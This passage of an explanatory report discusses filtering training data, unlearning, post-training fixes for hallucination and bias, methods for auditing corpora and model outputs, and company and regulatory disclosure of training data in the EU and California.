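After token removal, a model trained to refuse medical questions refused about twice as many of them as an unfiltered model given the same training, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Removing toxic text, by contrast, has been found to make toxicity harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford explain that a model can easily distinguish medical vocabulary it has never learned from words it knows. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a different way. The problem is greater with stereotypes, because "nurse" and "she" are both harmless words that no filter could sensibly delete.

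### Filtering for accuracy

There is less evidence about filtering for accuracy. The experiments with planted falsehoods described earlier show that false text can cause false answers, so removing it should help. But they don't show how much an accuracy filter like the one used for JoyAI-LLM Flash would improve a model trained on an ordinary web corpus. A direct test would be to train two models on the same crawl, one with the least accurate pages removed and the other with an equal number of other pages removed.

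An accuracy filter also can't fix errors that don't come from false text. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues that factual errors come mainly from the corpus's uneven coverage of facts, together with the way pretraining works, and not from polluted data. A model may give a true but rarely mentioned fact too low a probability even if every page about it is correct. This fits the birthday example from Kalai and colleagues. The filter could make the problem worse if it removed some of the few pages on an obscure subject.

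Post-training can reduce these errors without a new corpus. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) changed the preference data used for DPO. They swapped the labels wherever the preferred answer was less factual than the rejected one. They also added made-up false answers and gave extra weight to pairs whose answers clearly differed in accuracy. The rate of false statements by Qwen3 8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The method depends on knowing which answers are factual, so it needs trusted outside information, as do the corrections for slanted ratings.

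### Changing the data or fixing the model later

The main advantage of filtering a subject out of the training data is that the model's ability in it is hard to restore. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading method of "unlearning", which retrains a finished model to scramble its representation of a subject. They trained each model on medical text to see how quickly its ability returned. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to recover as the unlearned model, while the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. This matters most for open models, which anyone can train further.

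Fixes made after pretraining are faster and cheaper. Pretraining a large model can take weeks, so waiting for a new corpus is rarely practical when a developer discovers a problem after release. But these later fixes can fail or harm the model. In Trhlik and colleagues' tests on finished models, one method lowered bias by removing the information that a simple classifier could use to detect gender. When applied to race, the same method did not lower overall bias and made the models less accurate. Training that directly penalised gender stereotypes reduced bias the most, but also caused the largest loss of language skill.

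Thaler and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo write about women far more often, but Yahia and colleagues saw little change in which of two ready-made sentences such models preferred. The change in what the model writes may be enough for someone who only reads a chatbot's answers. The remaining preference matters more to a company that uses the model to score or rank text, or that trains it further.

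Developers can combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. They then trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model.

Combining the approaches makes it harder to choose a filter, because a corpus that produces the better base model may produce the worse chatbot. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on clean text was 8 points less toxic before any tuning but 11 points more toxic after DPO. A developer who tested only the base models would have chosen the corpus that led to the more toxic chatbot.

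## What audits of datasets and outputs can find, and what they have changed

A developer choosing between two corpora needs to know what each contains and how models trained on it behave. An audit is a systematic check of a corpus's contents or a model's behavior. Developers can audit their own corpora, but outsiders can usually test only a model's answers.

### Documenting a dataset

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who will maintain it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) still lists datasheets among the tools for disclosing the sources of training data. Also in 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed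 data statements for text datasets, which cover who wrote the text, who labelled it and which variety of the language it uses. To complete a data statement for C4, its developers would have had to find out how much African American Language it contains.

Filling in a datasheet can reveal a defect, but the datasheet can only include what the dataset's creators know. Someone who publishes a collection of product reviews could answer every question honestly and still not mention that one review in ten is fake, because nobody checked. Readers can't check either unless they have the data.

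### Searching a corpus for defects

An auditor who has the corpus can decide what to look for and search every document with a word list, a text-matching program or a classifier. People then read a sample of the results to see how often the tool is wrong. Deas and colleagues used this method to look for African American Language, and Waight and colleagues used it to look for state media.

The reading matters because small error rates distort the count of anything rare. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of documents as containing false medical claims. The readers find that it catches 80% of such documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If the true share is $t$, then

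$$0.8\,t+0.005\,(1-t)=0.01$$

which makes $t$ about 0.63%. Only half of the flagged documents contain a false claim.

Reading documents at random, without a classifier, is a poor way to find rare defects. If auditors read $n$ random documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that the share of bad documents is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean documents, up to 0.3% of the corpus could still be bad, which would be 29 million documents in a pool the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication. To rule out the 0.001% share in Alber and colleagues' medical experiment, auditors would have to read about 300,000 documents, so in practice they need to know what they are looking for.

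A search of the corpus can establish that a defect is present and roughly how much of it there is, but finding out what a model learned from it requires an ablation.

### Matching an answer to its sources

Other audits work backwards from a model's output to its training data. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which shows users of its OLMo models where phrases in an answer occur in the training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then displays documents that contain them, starting with those most relevant to the conversation.

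The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds because the developers built an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the index. The program finds them by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 42 steps.

A match proves that the words are in the corpus, but not that the model learned them from that document. Advice to drink plenty of water appears on thousands of pages, and deleting any one of them would change nothing. The model might also have produced the same words by chance from general patterns.

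Failing to find a match proves even less. A model can learn a false claim from a hundred pages that each word it differently, or it can get the details wrong, as with the number of arrests in the bushfire rumour. If the corpus is secret, auditors can only test for memorised text from outside, as Waight and colleagues did by prompting models with the openings of official phrases.

### Estimating a document's influence

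Influence estimates address the question of cause more directly. The ideal test would be to retrain the model without a document and see whether the answer became less likely. Since nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents, researchers use calculus to predict the result. If training used $N$ documents, the amount that document $z$ added to the log probability of answer $y$ is roughly

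$$\frac{1}{N}\,g_y^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the direction of parameter change that would make the document more probable, and $g_y$ is the direction that would make the answer more probable. If the two point the same way, training on the document helped to produce the answer. If they are unrelated, the result is near zero. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss rises in each direction. The formula divides by it because a document can move the parameters further in directions where the loss on the rest of the corpus rises less.

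For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ is a table with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, so researchers approximate it. They also need to compute $g_z$ for every document they want to check, and doing so for the whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining on it again.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much individual training documents influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they searched only part of the training data. They found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when it contained the answer's key phrases in the opposite order. A page that names a country and then its capital would therefore have little influence on an answer that names the capital first.

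These estimates are less reliable than an ablation. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks, the estimates often match poorly with the results of retraining without the document. The formula also assumes a tiny change to the corpus, so it may fail for a large group of documents, such as all the fake reviews. Researchers can sensibly use it to shortlist suspect documents, then remove those from a small model's training data and see what changes.

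### Changing one detail in the prompt

Someone who only has chat access to a model can still audit it by sending two prompts that differ in one detail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, call collections of such pairs counterfactual datasets. In one of their examples, a program rates the emotion in "I am a Black woman and I love this song" and in the same sentence about a white man, and the two ratings should be equal.

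Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours men when it screens job applicants. The auditor takes 500 CVs, makes two copies of each, and names the applicant James in one and Emma in the other. For each copy, the auditor opens a new conversation with the model and asks whether to interview the applicant.

| Model's answers for the two copies of a CV | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Invite both | 260 |
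| Invite only James | 40 |
| Invite only Emma | 20 |
| Reject both | 180 |

James gets an invitation 60% of the time and Emma 56%, a gap of 4 percentage points. With $n$ pairs, of which $b$ favour James and $c$ favour Emma, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The measured gap is 4 points with a margin of error of 3.0 points, so the true gap is probably between 1 and 7 points. If the auditor had used 500 CVs for James and 500 different ones for Emma, the margin would have been 6.1 points, and a gap of 4 could easily have been due to chance. Pairing reduces the margin because it removes the differences between one CV and another. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,500 pairs.

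The margin of error applies only to these two names. "Emma" and "James" may also suggest different ages or social classes, and adding more CVs would not fix that, so a better test would use many names for each gender. It should also check for randomness, because a chatbot can give different answers to an identical prompt. Sending the James copy twice shows how many of the 60 split decisions might have occurred without changing the name. Auditors who test many details at once also need a stricter standard, because 20 independent tests of details that make no difference have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm at the usual 95% level.

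If the gap holds up, the name caused it, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The test can't show whether the model learned the preference from web text, example answers or raters. The same limit applies to Chu and Hou's brand names. Not every gap is unfair, since a doctor has good reason to treat a 30-year-old patient differently from an 85-year-old.

Zhang and colleagues point out flaws in the test sets themselves: most are only in English, the people paid to write or label examples can add their own biases, and examples taken from the web may already be slanted. Auditors also have to test the task that matters to them, because a model can state a fact correctly and still make decisions as if it were false, as in Tian and Rizoiu's card game.

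### Audits that changed a dataset or a model

A search of the LAION-5B dataset led to its withdrawal. The German nonprofit LAION had published this list of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Thiel started with images that LAION's safety classifier had rated as probably unsafe, then compared them with databases of digital fingerprints from known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

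LAION took the dataset down immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. The image fingerprints used to find these links could only identify images the organisations already knew about, and the reissue did not affect copies of the old list or models already trained on it. It also doesn't show that a model trained on the new version would behave differently. Only about one link in 2.6 million was removed, so the effect on a model's output may be too small to measure, though changing the output was not the main reason for removing them.

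An older case includes a follow-up test, though of face-analysis programs rather than generative models. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial programs often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions that August.

| Program | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
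| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% in the second, so the audit is a more likely cause of the improvement than a general trend among such programs. Microsoft said that it had expanded and revised its training data, but it also changed the classifier, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the data. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the photographs from the first audit, so the companies could have tuned their programs to them.

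The evidence for language models is weaker. In the before-and-after experiments described earlier, such as the one that deleted toxic sentences, researchers changed their own corpora rather than tracking how a commercial developer responded to an outside audit. When an outsider finds a slant in a chatbot, it is hard to tell what the developer did about it. Companies replace their models every few months and rarely say how the data changed, so a slant could disappear from the next version for many reasons. Some slants persist, such as the pro-government lean in Chinese that Waight and colleagues still found in 2026 models.

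### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Twelve questions cover how a company acquired its data. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether others could recreate it.

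| Company | Score on how it acquired its data | Score on what the data contains and who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Outsiders need the information in the last column to judge whether a corpus's sources are skewed, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero on it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. The index leaves out nonprofits, including more open ones such as the Allen Institute for AI.

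The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the scoring changed. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the researchers added companies they had not scored before. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index has also prompted disclosure. When the researchers showed companies their provisional 2025 scores, many clarified or added information, which raised the final scores by nearly 10 points on average. This process requires companies to cooperate. Seven of the 23 the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 14 the year before.

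Developers can release a model for anyone to download without releasing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the data description that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checked the documentation of 39 models. The documentation fully explained how developers had selected and prepared the data for only seven models, and it gave no information on measures against bias for 38.5%. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may also not pass on the documentation that the original developer published.

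### Europe's public summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the duty took effect in August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market, and enforcement began in August 2026. Developers must use an official template to state, among other things, whether they trained on text from other models, how they processed the data and how they removed illegal content.

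The template also asks for the top 10% of web domains a developer crawled. That list could be very useful to an auditor, who might spot a hair-styling site or a state newspaper near the top. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear how to measure the size of domains, or whether to rank them separately for text, images and other types of content.

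The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes its findings as of early August. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up the pages. None listed the websites they had crawled. Some wording was too vague to show what a developer had done, such as a statement that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.

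AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally, now covers 80 summaries and lists 46 other models that appear to need one. In August, AIAL could find no summaries from DeepSeek or Tencent, but both companies have since published them. The start of enforcement is a more likely cause than AIAL's grades, although AIAL also shares its findings with the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the rule. The office is now investigating compliance.

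| Model | Developer | Grade for transparency | Grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades reflect AIAL's reading of the law, and the lab focuses mainly on people who want to enforce their rights, for instance over copyrighted work. Even a good summary would leave out much of what determines a model's slant. Two developers could truthfully name Common Crawl as a source and still have very different corpora if only one of them used a Wikipedia-based quality filter.

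Regulators won't fill that gap. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular content went into the training data. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviewed European and American rules and proposals and found none that requires developers to measure how much a given work influences a model's output.

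The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must train these systems on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model may struggle to examine that model's training data, which it has never seen.

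### California's law and the case for secrecy

California has required summaries of training data since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what developers must cover, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning, the collection dates and any use of synthetic data. The law covers models released since 2022 but requires only a high-level summary, which is what companies have provided. OpenAI's summary mentions public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, a description that would fit nearly every large chatbot.

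xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect, and that forcing it to publish one violates its right to free speech.

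California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare models and judge where a model's biases might come from. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

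Companies also have a legal reason to disclose little about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, and that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Secrecy therefore makes sense for a company, but the public has less reason to accept this argument, since it is strongest for companies that used material they had no right to use.

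IBM's perfect scores on data show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM mostly sells to other businesses and may have less to lose than a company competing to build the most capable chatbot. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers are reluctant to admit that they all rely on much the same public data. If they do, a list of sources would reveal little to competitors. The real trade secrets would be the filters and the proportions of each kind of text, which are also what an auditor most needs to know.

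Confidential access could partly address the trade-secret objection, because an outside auditor could search the corpus for a particular defect and publish only the results, without revealing the data mixture. Companies already earn a point on the index for giving a third party direct access to their training data, but few do.
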